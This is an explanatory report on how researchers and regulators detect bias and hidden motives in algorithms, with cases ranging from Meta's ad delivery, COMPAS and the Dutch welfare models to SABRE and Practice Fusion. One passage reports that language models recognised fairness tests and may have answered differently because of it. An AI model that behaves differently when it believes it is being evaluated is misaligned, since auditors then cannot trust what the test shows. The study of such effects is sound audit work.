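The platform holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Meta, Facebook's owner, values an ad at the advertiser's bid times the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. Suppose a lumber company bids $10 a click, and the platform predicts that 3 percent of men and 2 percent of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 0.30 for a man and 0.20 for a woman. If a rival ad is worth 0.25 for either, the platform will show the lumber ad to the men and the rival ad to the women. A modest difference in predicted interest can therefore produce an almost entirely male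 audience.

Ali and colleagues narrowed down the causes by changing one thing at a time. Identical ads reached an audience that was over 55 percent men on a very low budget and under 45 percent men on a high one. This fits the idea that women are more expensive to reach because other advertisers compete harder for them. In another experiment, they made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently. Viewers could not have been reacting to the pictures, so the platform must have classified the images automatically.

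These experiments could not show whether Facebook's predictions were right, because an outsider does not know how many women would have clicked on the lumber ad if they had seen it. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists real differences in how often groups respond to ads as one cause of skew, alongside predicted relevance and competition between advertisers. As with Evolv's data on commuting distance, an accurate prediction can still shut a group out.

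### The 2022 settlement and its correction

The US government sued Meta in June 2022 over housing ads and settled the case within a week. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System, which raises or lowers bids during a campaign so that the audience more closely resembles the people eligible to see the ad.

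*Variance* here is half the sum, over all groups, of the absolute difference between a group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's actual views. If men had been half of the eligible audience for the lumber ad, its variance would have been ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 40 percent. The settlement required a variance of at most 10 percent by sex in 91.7 percent of housing ads with more than 1,000 views, and by estimated race in 81.0 percent of them. The Justice Department said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

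Meta met these targets in its official reviews. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports shares of 95.1 percent of ads by sex and 85.5 percent by race for May to August 2024. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, recalculated Meta's figures and found no difference. But it used totals that Meta had supplied, so the match mainly shows that Meta's arithmetic was correct.

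Imana and colleagues ran the first fully independent test. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as shampoo and golf, and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the correction on. In all 18 pairs they compared by race, variance was above 10 percent without the correction and below 10 percent with it. This result overstates how much they could verify, because they did not know the makeup of the eligible audience and estimated it from the average of the corrected ads, which partly assumes that the correction works.

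The raw audience shares avoid this problem. The audience for a hair product ad was 60 to 65 percent Black without the correction and 43 to 44 percent Black when the ad was declared as housing. Meta had announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair ad as employment or credit, its audience was still 55 to 60 percent Black. They tried only one ad in this comparison, on three audiences, but the result suggests that Meta applied the correction more weakly to ads that no court was monitoring.

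Corrected ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12 percent more. In four of six comparisons with the hair ad, both groups saw less of the ad, an outcome called *levelling down*. The settlement's measure allows this because it compares shares instead of the number of people reached. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

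Large campaigns could also escape the limit. The race target lets 19 percent of ads exceed it, and in data on political ads the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all views. Imana and colleagues say the settlement would permit Meta to exempt its largest customers, but they don't claim that Meta does so.

Earlier research found that advertisers could do better by splitting a budget into separate campaigns for each group. Corpus and Koenecke adapted this method for an American state agency whose Google ads offered help to small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but its ads went disproportionately to men. Google does not assign a sex to every user, so splitting the campaign only between men and women would have excluded some people. The researchers included these users in their campaigns, which reduced the skew at a lower cost than a more detailed split.

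European equality bodies have begun to rely on outside tests. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook had mainly shown women ads for "typically female professions", as Dotto reported for CNN. Tests by the campaign group Global Witness were enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October, which Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). This approach is close to the rebuttable presumption that Cofone and Strandburg propose, except that the figures came from critics rather than the company.

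### Language models that screen applicants

In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that clearly favoured white names and the only one that clearly favoured men. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, two weakly favoured them, and four showed no clear difference. Twelve of the 13 were also tested for sex bias, and ten of those favoured women.

| Model | Released | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
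|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points for white names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not clear | 5.80 points for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points for Black names | 0.84 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not clear | Not clear |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 points for Black names | 0.67 points for women |

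Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, which shapes how a finished model behaves, first overcorrected the bias in the original text and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but their test cannot establish it, because they had only one model from 2023 and could not see how any company had trained its models. They also could not tell whether a company intended to favour Black applicants or did so by accident while trying to remove the opposite bias.

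Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. Chance alone would make about two of their 36 planned comparisons between groups look significant at the usual 5 percent level, so they applied a stricter standard, which none met. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was too uncertain to count as significant.

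Finding no difference means little if the test could not have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial biases in some of their data. Their method measured a planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a bias of 0.10 from zero. It could have missed small biases, especially in lending and medicine.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. They share only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, and most of the recent gaps Gao and colleagues found are about one percentage point or less.

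### Why the results point in different directions

Other tests have found clear penalties for minorities or women. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) cites one in which Black women received the worst advice across 42 differently worded prompts, and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which models favoured white women's names in hiring and pay. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the age of the models explains part of the disagreement, but the tests also involve different tasks, such as writing an email, suggesting a salary, rating one applicant or ranking several.

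An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minorities when rating requests one at a time but penalised some minorities when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring. When they reran the original aid requests on their own models, the results leaned the same way as in the earlier study but were too uncertain to be conclusive. This suggests that the materials were a cause of the different findings, but does not show which feature of the materials mattered.

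Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect at least comparable to any that Vohra and Ravikiran found for race. A tester who always put white names first could easily mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded their instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points worse. But the random draw had put those names on weaker applications, and the difference fell to 0.01 once they compared different names on the same applications.

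Language models can also recognise a test. When four candidates had identical applications and names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The models may have ranked the candidates equal because they recognised the test, or simply because the applications were the same, since they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications, rotated so that each race had strong and weak applications equally often. Without being asked, the models identified these as bias tests only 2 percent of the time.

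Averages can hide inconsistent decisions about individual candidates. In Gao and colleagues' data, the model GPT-oss-120b accepted only the white name in 1,382 pairs and only the Black name in 1,421, so it showed no clear racial gap. But its answers differed in almost 12 percent of pairs. It accepted only 13 percent of candidates, so more than 40 percent of those it accepted would have been refused under the other name. Some of this may be random variation between runs, which a tester could measure by submitting each CV twice under the same name and counting how often the answer changed.

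Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a related instability in nearly one million CV summaries written by four models. When the candidate's name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism shifted slightly, mostly in extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, these shifts helped and hurt candidates about equally. An ordinary comparison of groups could therefore miss that individual candidates gained or lost because of their names.

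### What a changed name leaves out

Most of these tests signal race or sex only through a name. A name may also suggest social class, so a difference in results between two names may not be due to race alone. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* cites research on other signals, in which models made racist decisions based on dialect, and the prose of CVs revealed applicants' identity after researchers had removed identifying details.

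Changing only the first name on each CV tests whether a model treats applicants differently because of their names. The test could have missed the Amazon tool's penalty for the word "women's", because the rest of each CV stays the same. Men and women submit CVs that differ in other ways too, and a model that ignores names can still disadvantage one group through those differences.

Barach's method detects a proxy's influence only if the tester has listed that proxy. He ran into this limit with public census data, using high income as a stand-in for being hired. He neutralised sex, race and age, and corrected the decisions that changed as a result. The ratio of selection rates improved substantially but did not reach legal parity, because supposedly neutral features still carried information about the protected traits.

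The invented applicants are also simpler than real ones. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision and, like Gao and colleagues, gave the models short, standard instructions. A commercial screening product, such as the Workday software at issue in a class action, may add its own instructions, data and threshold. To learn how its tool treats applicants, an employer would have to test the whole product on CVs like the ones it receives.

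## Studies with the model or its records in hand

Outside tests can show that a system treats groups differently, but they rarely show why, or whether its predictions about real people came true. A test that uses invented job applicants, for example, can't check predictions about job performance, because the applicants never do the job. Researchers who obtain a system's records can compare its predictions with what happened later, and those who obtain the model itself can change one input at a time as often as they like.

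### A health programme that predicted cost

American health systems use commercial models to find patients with complex needs who should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such model, which affects millions of patients. At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. The model was trained to predict the cost of care, and less is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care.

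Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's bills but only $1,600 to a Black patient's, because the Black patient sees doctors less often. If the programme takes everyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000, a white patient qualifies with four illnesses but a Black patient needs five, even when the model predicts both patients' costs exactly.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that 46.5 percent of the patients who get extra help would be Black if the disparity were removed, up from 17.7 percent.

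An outsider who counted the patients in the programme would have seen only that the share of Black patients was low, and the hospital could have replied that fewer Black patients were seriously ill. Changing a patient's recorded race might not have affected the score, since lower bills were enough to lower it. Even checking the model against its own target label might have found nothing wrong. To find the cause, the researchers needed each patient's risk score, costs and medical evidence of illness.

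With all three, they could trace the bias to the label, which also suggested predicting something closer to illness as a remedy. The 46.5 percent figure is less certain than the source of the bias, because it depends on how one measures illness and is an estimate of what a different selection would do, not a trial result.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of re-offending. The scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe shared the basics of its formula with the news organisation but kept the specific calculations secret.

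ProPublica could still study the scores, because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office in Broward County handed over the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the people assessed before trial, matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as re-offending. They treated any score above 4 as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

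| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Re-arrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not re-arrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Not re-arrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Wrongly rated higher risk, as a share of those not re-arrested | 45% | 23% |
| Wrongly rated low risk, as a share of those re-arrested | 28% | 48% |
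| Re-arrested, as a share of those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as similar white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the rating meant much the same for everyone, because about six in ten of the people who received it were arrested again, whatever their race.

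### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these measures constrain each other. For any group, let

- p be the share of the group who re-offend, called the *base rate*
- PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people rated high risk who re-offend
- FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of re-offenders rated low risk
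- FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of non-re-offenders rated high risk, or the wrongful high-risk rate

Then

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

This follows from counting. Re-offenders with a high-risk rating make up p × (1−FNR) of the group. For each of them, there are (1−PPV)/PPV non-re-offenders with the same rating. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group who were rated high-risk but did not re-offend, and dividing by 1−p gives the share of non-re-offenders who were rated high-risk.

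Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same PPV of 0.6 and the same FNR of 0.4, but half of group A re-offends and only 30 percent of group B does:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Re-offend | 500 | 300 |
| Re-offend, rated high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Do not re-offend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not re-offend, rated high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Wrongful high-risk rate | 40% | 17% |

The rating treats the groups equally in the sense Northpointe cared about, since 60 percent of the people rated high-risk in each group re-offend. But people in group A who don't re-offend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as those in the other group. In Broward County, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants re-offended. Because those rates differed, a rating that meant the same for both groups had to produce unequal error rates of some kind, so ProPublica and Northpointe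 could both be right about the same data.

The formula doesn't show that the gap had to be as large as it was. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the wrongful high-risk rate for Black defendants to the white level, while keeping the PPVs equal, would mean missing around 70 percent of Black re-offenders instead of 28 percent. But if the PPVs can differ slightly, many other combinations are possible, and a court system could reach some of them by using a different threshold for each group.

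A related theorem concerns the scores before anyone applies a threshold. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 70 percent of the people in each group who score 0.7 go on to re-offend. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that if a score is calibrated, its average must differ between the groups for re-offenders, non-re-offenders or both, unless the groups re-offend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

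*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates once a threshold turns them into yes-or-no ratings. Suppose everyone in group A has a re-offending score of either 0.67 or 0.36, everyone in group B scores either 0.46 or 0.20, and anyone above 0.4 is rated high risk. With the right numbers of people at each score, every score matches the actual re-offending rate, and in both groups 30 percent of people who don't re-offend are rated high risk and 40 percent of those who do are rated low risk. But "high risk" then means a 67 percent chance of re-offending in group A and a 46 percent chance in group B, so a judge who sees only the label would be too harsh on group B.

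Which measure matters most depends on how the rating is used. If a high-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have been re-arrested would serve an average of 5.4 extra months at ProPublica's error rates, compared with 2.8 for white defendants who would not have been. Some risk scores are used to offer help, and a mistaken high-risk rating could then benefit the person. ProPublica's measure seems better when the consequence is jail, because it covers the people who would be punished for something they would not have done.

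### Doubts about the COMPAS records

All these figures rely on arrests as a proxy for crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so many people recorded as not re-offending may have re-offended. If 60 percent of each group in the invented example re-offended, and police caught five-sixths of the re-offenders in group A but only half of those in group B, the records would show base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and the conflict between the measures would come from policing.

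Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year data. The mistake does not affect Chouldechova's argument, because the formula holds for any set of counts, but the exact percentages are less reliable than their frequent repetition suggests.

Researchers also dispute what drives the scores. ProPublica calculated that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later re-offending. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to reconstruct part of the formula from public data. It concludes that the score varies with age along a curve instead of a straight line, and that it does not necessarily depend on race once an analyst allows for this. Chouldechova's adjusted comparison, in which Black non-re-offenders had 1.72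 times the odds of a high-risk rating, also treats the effect of age as a straight line. The error rates are unequal either way, but their cause is uncertain, and publishing the formula would settle much of the argument.

The same reconstruction suggests that officials may often miscalculate COMPAS scores. A defendant could hardly detect such an error without knowing the formula.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

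Data protection regulators can demand records that journalists cannot. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, used this power to investigate how the tax administration handled childcare benefits for about 583,000 households. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

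The tax administration chose whom to check partly by using a model that scored applications for risk. The authority found that the model used nationality, Dutch or not Dutch, as an indicator, so it received the trait itself rather than a proxy. The authority's English summary, *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, explains that this was unlawful because the administration did not need the information to assess risk. In November 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

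According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the model also learned from its own results with no meaningful human oversight, which created a loop that flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. It is unclear how many of the false accusations began with the model. Officials also chose families in other ways, and people decided how harshly to treat those under suspicion. The records are strong evidence of a discriminatory input but weaker evidence that the model caused the scandal.

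The authority has since questioned other tax algorithms. In October 2025, Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* reported the authority's finding that about half of the algorithms for tasks such as checking tax returns lacked a proper justification. The tax office considered the conclusion exaggerated.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

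From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients using a model it built with the consultancy Accenture. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year, sometimes with home visits. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the code and the trained model, and by accident it also obtained the training data without the fraud labels.

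The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine questions. It had 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The reporters ran a matched-input test on it with real records. They made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to "man" and everyone in the other to "woman", and compared how many people in each copy scored above the threshold for the riskiest tenth.

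Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the high-risk cutoff. People were 2.22 times as likely to score above it with poor Dutch as with good Dutch, and language is an imperfect proxy for ethnic background. Parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their normal share, but changing only the number of children, from none to one, had a small effect. Most of the parents' disadvantage therefore came from features that go with having children, such as a past relationship. An outsider could not have separated these effects without being able to run the model.

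The training data also revealed a fault that could not be found from the model alone. The data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was the most influential input, and being young raised the score, so the model rated young people as more suspicious on the basis of very few examples.

The model was also not good at finding fraud. The city's own evaluation found it 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21 percent of cases, so the model would find roughly 32 breaches per 100 investigations instead of 21.

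The study's main gap is that Rotterdam withheld the records of who had committed fraud. The reporters could show that women got higher scores, but they couldn't calculate an error profile or check whether women broke the rules more often. The 2.22 figure measures how strongly the model penalised people for speaking poor Dutch, not how many people the city wrongly investigated as a result.

Rotterdam's code contained a script to test for unequal treatment of groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The journalists did not publish until 2023, although some later accounts credit them with stopping the system.

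### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to choose which new welfare applications to investigate, so that the city would carry out fewer investigations and a higher share of them would find a real problem. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type that people can read, and its 15 features did not include sex, nationality or age. The city also consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, and the recipients' council told it to stop. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes the project, based on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

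Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

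Most of the measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones were labelled "worth investigating". Because these base rates differ so much, the city faced the same conflict as in the COMPAS dispute. It chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

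To reduce the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, and the gap almost disappeared. But the difference in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did a disadvantage for full-time parents, which the city had not tested for.

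In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers would have and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also biased in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

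The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. This made the threshold too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it may be due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, the margin of error would be about 3.1 points, which is larger than the 2.2-point gap. If it wrongly flagged 30 percent of the men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would be too large a difference to dismiss as chance.

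Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted another year of testing, but admitted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

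Bias remained after the pilot ended because the work went back to the city's caseworkers, and the city's earlier tests had found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Few agencies measure human decisions this way before replacing them. Without that comparison, the model's errors would have been much harder to judge.

The case is good evidence that openness and care do not guarantee a fair model, and that a correction that works on old records can fail on new people. It also shows that inspection can work, since the city measured the failure and acted on it after a few months. However, *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process and choosing cases better than staff do. The city last changed the entry in September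 2025, but it does not include the pilot's results.

### Recruiters, a machine, and both together

A model usually works alongside people, so its records alone may not show what happens to applicants. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared shortlists at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a model has first given recruiters a list of 100 candidates, which they can review or skip before searching themselves. The study covers 58,765 vacancies and about 1.35 million contacts over 27 months.

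The measure is the share of available women whom the recruiters contacted divided by the corresponding share of men, the same kind of ratio as in the four-fifths rule.

| How the shortlist was made | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiter alone | 0.813 |
| Machine alone (its top candidates) | 0.699 |
| Recruiter and machine together | 0.854 |

The machine-only list is hypothetical, because a recruiter always made the final choice. The candidates recruiters picked from the machine's list had a ratio of 0.791, and those they found afterwards by searching had one of 0.876. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is fairer than either part. They suggest that the machine may have learned its bias from the period before Jobindex hid names and photographs from recruiters.

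The machine's lower ratio is well supported, but the combination's advantage is less certain. The text gives it as 0.063, although the averages in the table differ by only 0.041. The larger figure matches the gap between candidates found by recruiters working alone and those found by searching after looking at the machine's list.

More importantly, recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the kind of job. The machine's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 on the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list and 0.699 on all vacancies, which implies a ratio of about 0.68 where recruiters skipped it. The machine's rankings did not depend on which lists recruiters would skip, so the difference of about 0.03 probably existed before any recruiter acted. Most of the combination's advantage could therefore come from the choice of vacancies. Jobindex could test this by showing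 the list for a random half of vacancies.

The ratio also compares recruiters' choices with everyone in the database, whether or not they suit the job. If a month's vacancies are mostly for electricians, the ratio will be low even if recruiters are fair. When Kaya and Bogers compared men and women within 87 job categories, men still had the advantage in 85 percent of them, so the mix of jobs cannot fully explain the gap. But differences in experience or qualifications could explain some of the gap within a category. The study also covers only whom recruiters contacted, since Jobindex does not know who was hired.

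### Who grants access

Researchers manage to inspect an unusual selection of systems. ProPublica could use a strong public records law. Lighthouse Reports obtained a model from only one of dozens of cities, Rotterdam, after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. The city refused to release the training data, but sent charts in a web file whose code contained the real records. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities disclose far less.

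Amsterdam, by contrast, immediately gave the reporters everything they asked for. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city was confident at the time that it had built a fair system. Agencies with something to hide are presumably less willing to share, so discriminatory models may be underrepresented among the known cases. But journalists tend to pursue systems they already suspect, which has the opposite effect, so the known cases cannot show how common discriminatory models are.

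Access also comes with conditions. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself and returned only totals, which the reporters had to trust. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. At Jobindex, only Kaya could see the data, and he works for the company. Independent researchers cannot easily check the findings in either case, though that does not make them wrong.

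Complete records still cover only what someone chose to record. Welfare agencies, for example, learn most about the people they investigate and little about the rest, unless they also investigate a random sample. Records also seldom establish motive, such as whether a health model's developer chose to predict cost because it was convenient or because customers wanted to control spending.

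## Case reports of systems with hidden motives

Investigators usually need testimony, internal documents or an admission to establish a motive. American authorities obtained such evidence about the airline reservation system SABRE and the medical records company Practice Fusion. European courts have upheld a finding that Google favoured its own shopping service. The social network X has published some of the code behind its feed, but no authority has established that the feed serves a hidden purpose.

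### SABRE and the order of flights

American Airlines developed SABRE with IBM and launched it in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the country could use it to book seats on most airlines within minutes. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how American's employees noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, even when it was not the best one. The employees used the term "screen science" for their efforts to exploit this tendency.

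United and other airlines offered similar systems. In a notice in the Federal Register (1984), the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the industry, wrote that the owners claimed to display flights objectively, with the best ones first. In fact, they had programmed in a preference for their own flights and those of favoured competitors.

People wrote these ranking rules by hand rather than deriving them from data. An owner could choose criteria that happened to suit its own flights, such as particular connecting cities. It could also penalise its rivals directly. The Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985) gives a hypothetical example in which a customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. If United's system adds 30 minutes to every competitor's departure time, it ranks the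 Frontier flight as if it left at 12:30 and lists United first.

The screen still showed the true times, so an attentive agent would not have been fooled. But each screen had room for only eight flights, so a few such penalties could push a more convenient flight onto a second screen that the agent might never open.

According to the court, the advantage looked small but was apparently worth millions of dollars. Agencies using SABRE accounted for 43 percent of travel agents' revenue. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a 1983 analysis done for United. The analysis estimated that United earned 13 percent more when an agent used its system instead of another airline's. United estimated that the extra bookings brought it roughly $42 million in profit from 1978 to 1984. Consultants for rival airlines produced much higher figures, partly because they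 counted some revenue twice. GAO thought the evidence was too limited to determine the amount.

The motive is much clearer, because American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display of American's flights was the "competitive raison d'etre" for creating the system. Sandvig and colleagues quote him from a 1996 book, not from the hearing record.

Travel agents and competitors noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. They complained to Congress, which in 1982 asked the Board and the Justice Department to investigate. The following year the Board ordered the owners to hand over information about their systems, and rejected requests from United and American to withdraw the order. It concluded that agents could not reasonably avoid the bias, because it was often hard to detect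 and the owners could change it almost at will. Switching systems would not have helped, since the other airlines' systems were biased too.

### The 1984 rules and what came after them

The Board issued its final rules in July 1984, and they took effect that November. They banned biased displays and required system owners to charge all airlines on the same terms. The Board had proposed that owners tell participating airlines how they ranked flights, but the later text in the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) gave anyone who asked the right to see the ranking criteria, their weights and the programmers' specifications. Sandvig and colleagues date this wider duty to 1984.

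The rules did not end the dispute. To charge everyone the same, United and American raised some airlines' booking fees several-fold. Rivals alleged that the screens were still biased, but GAO did not examine how well the government enforced the ban. By 1992 the dispute was about differences that were harder to observe. GAO reported that agents might find it easier and more reliable to book flights on the airline that owned their reservation system than on other airlines. The two largest systems said that these differences had little effect on bookings, but that they were removing them anyway.

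A ban on ranking flights by airline also leaves room for criteria that look neutral but favour some airlines. For example, a traveller might be able to reach a small city in five hours with two flights on American, or in four and a half hours by changing from one small airline to another. A display that lists all same-airline connections first will put the slower trip on top, which favours airlines large enough to provide both flights. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) required each system to offer at least one display without this preference for same-airline connections.

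The Board had foreseen a similar problem with connecting cities. Most systems first chose the cities where passengers could change planes, then looked for flights through them. If a system's owner left out a rival's main connecting city, the rival's flights through that city would not appear at all.

The ban on bias expired on 31 July 2004, after the American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems. The Department acknowledged that a system without an airline owner could still sell favourable placement. In 2021 American, no longer Sabre's owner but its largest customer, sued Sabre over a similar practice. Skift (2021) reported that American alleged a new display misled agents into thinking that Delta had products American lacked, and that Sabre replied that the same deal was available to American. These were claims in a lawsuit, whereas the Board had made findings about the earlier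 displays.

### Practice Fusion and the opioid alerts

Doctors use electronic health records to keep notes and prescribe drugs. The software often includes *clinical decision support*, alerts that suggest a test or treatment when a patient's record meets certain criteria. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, presented these alerts to doctors as medical help while selling drug companies influence over the alerts.

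Practice Fusion, an electronic health records vendor, told drug makers how much its alerts could increase their sales, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020). It asked one opioid company for nearly $1 million to create alerts that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alerts and had a say in their design, according to Healthcare Innovation's *EHR Company Practice Fusion to Pay $145M in Opioid Kickback Case*.

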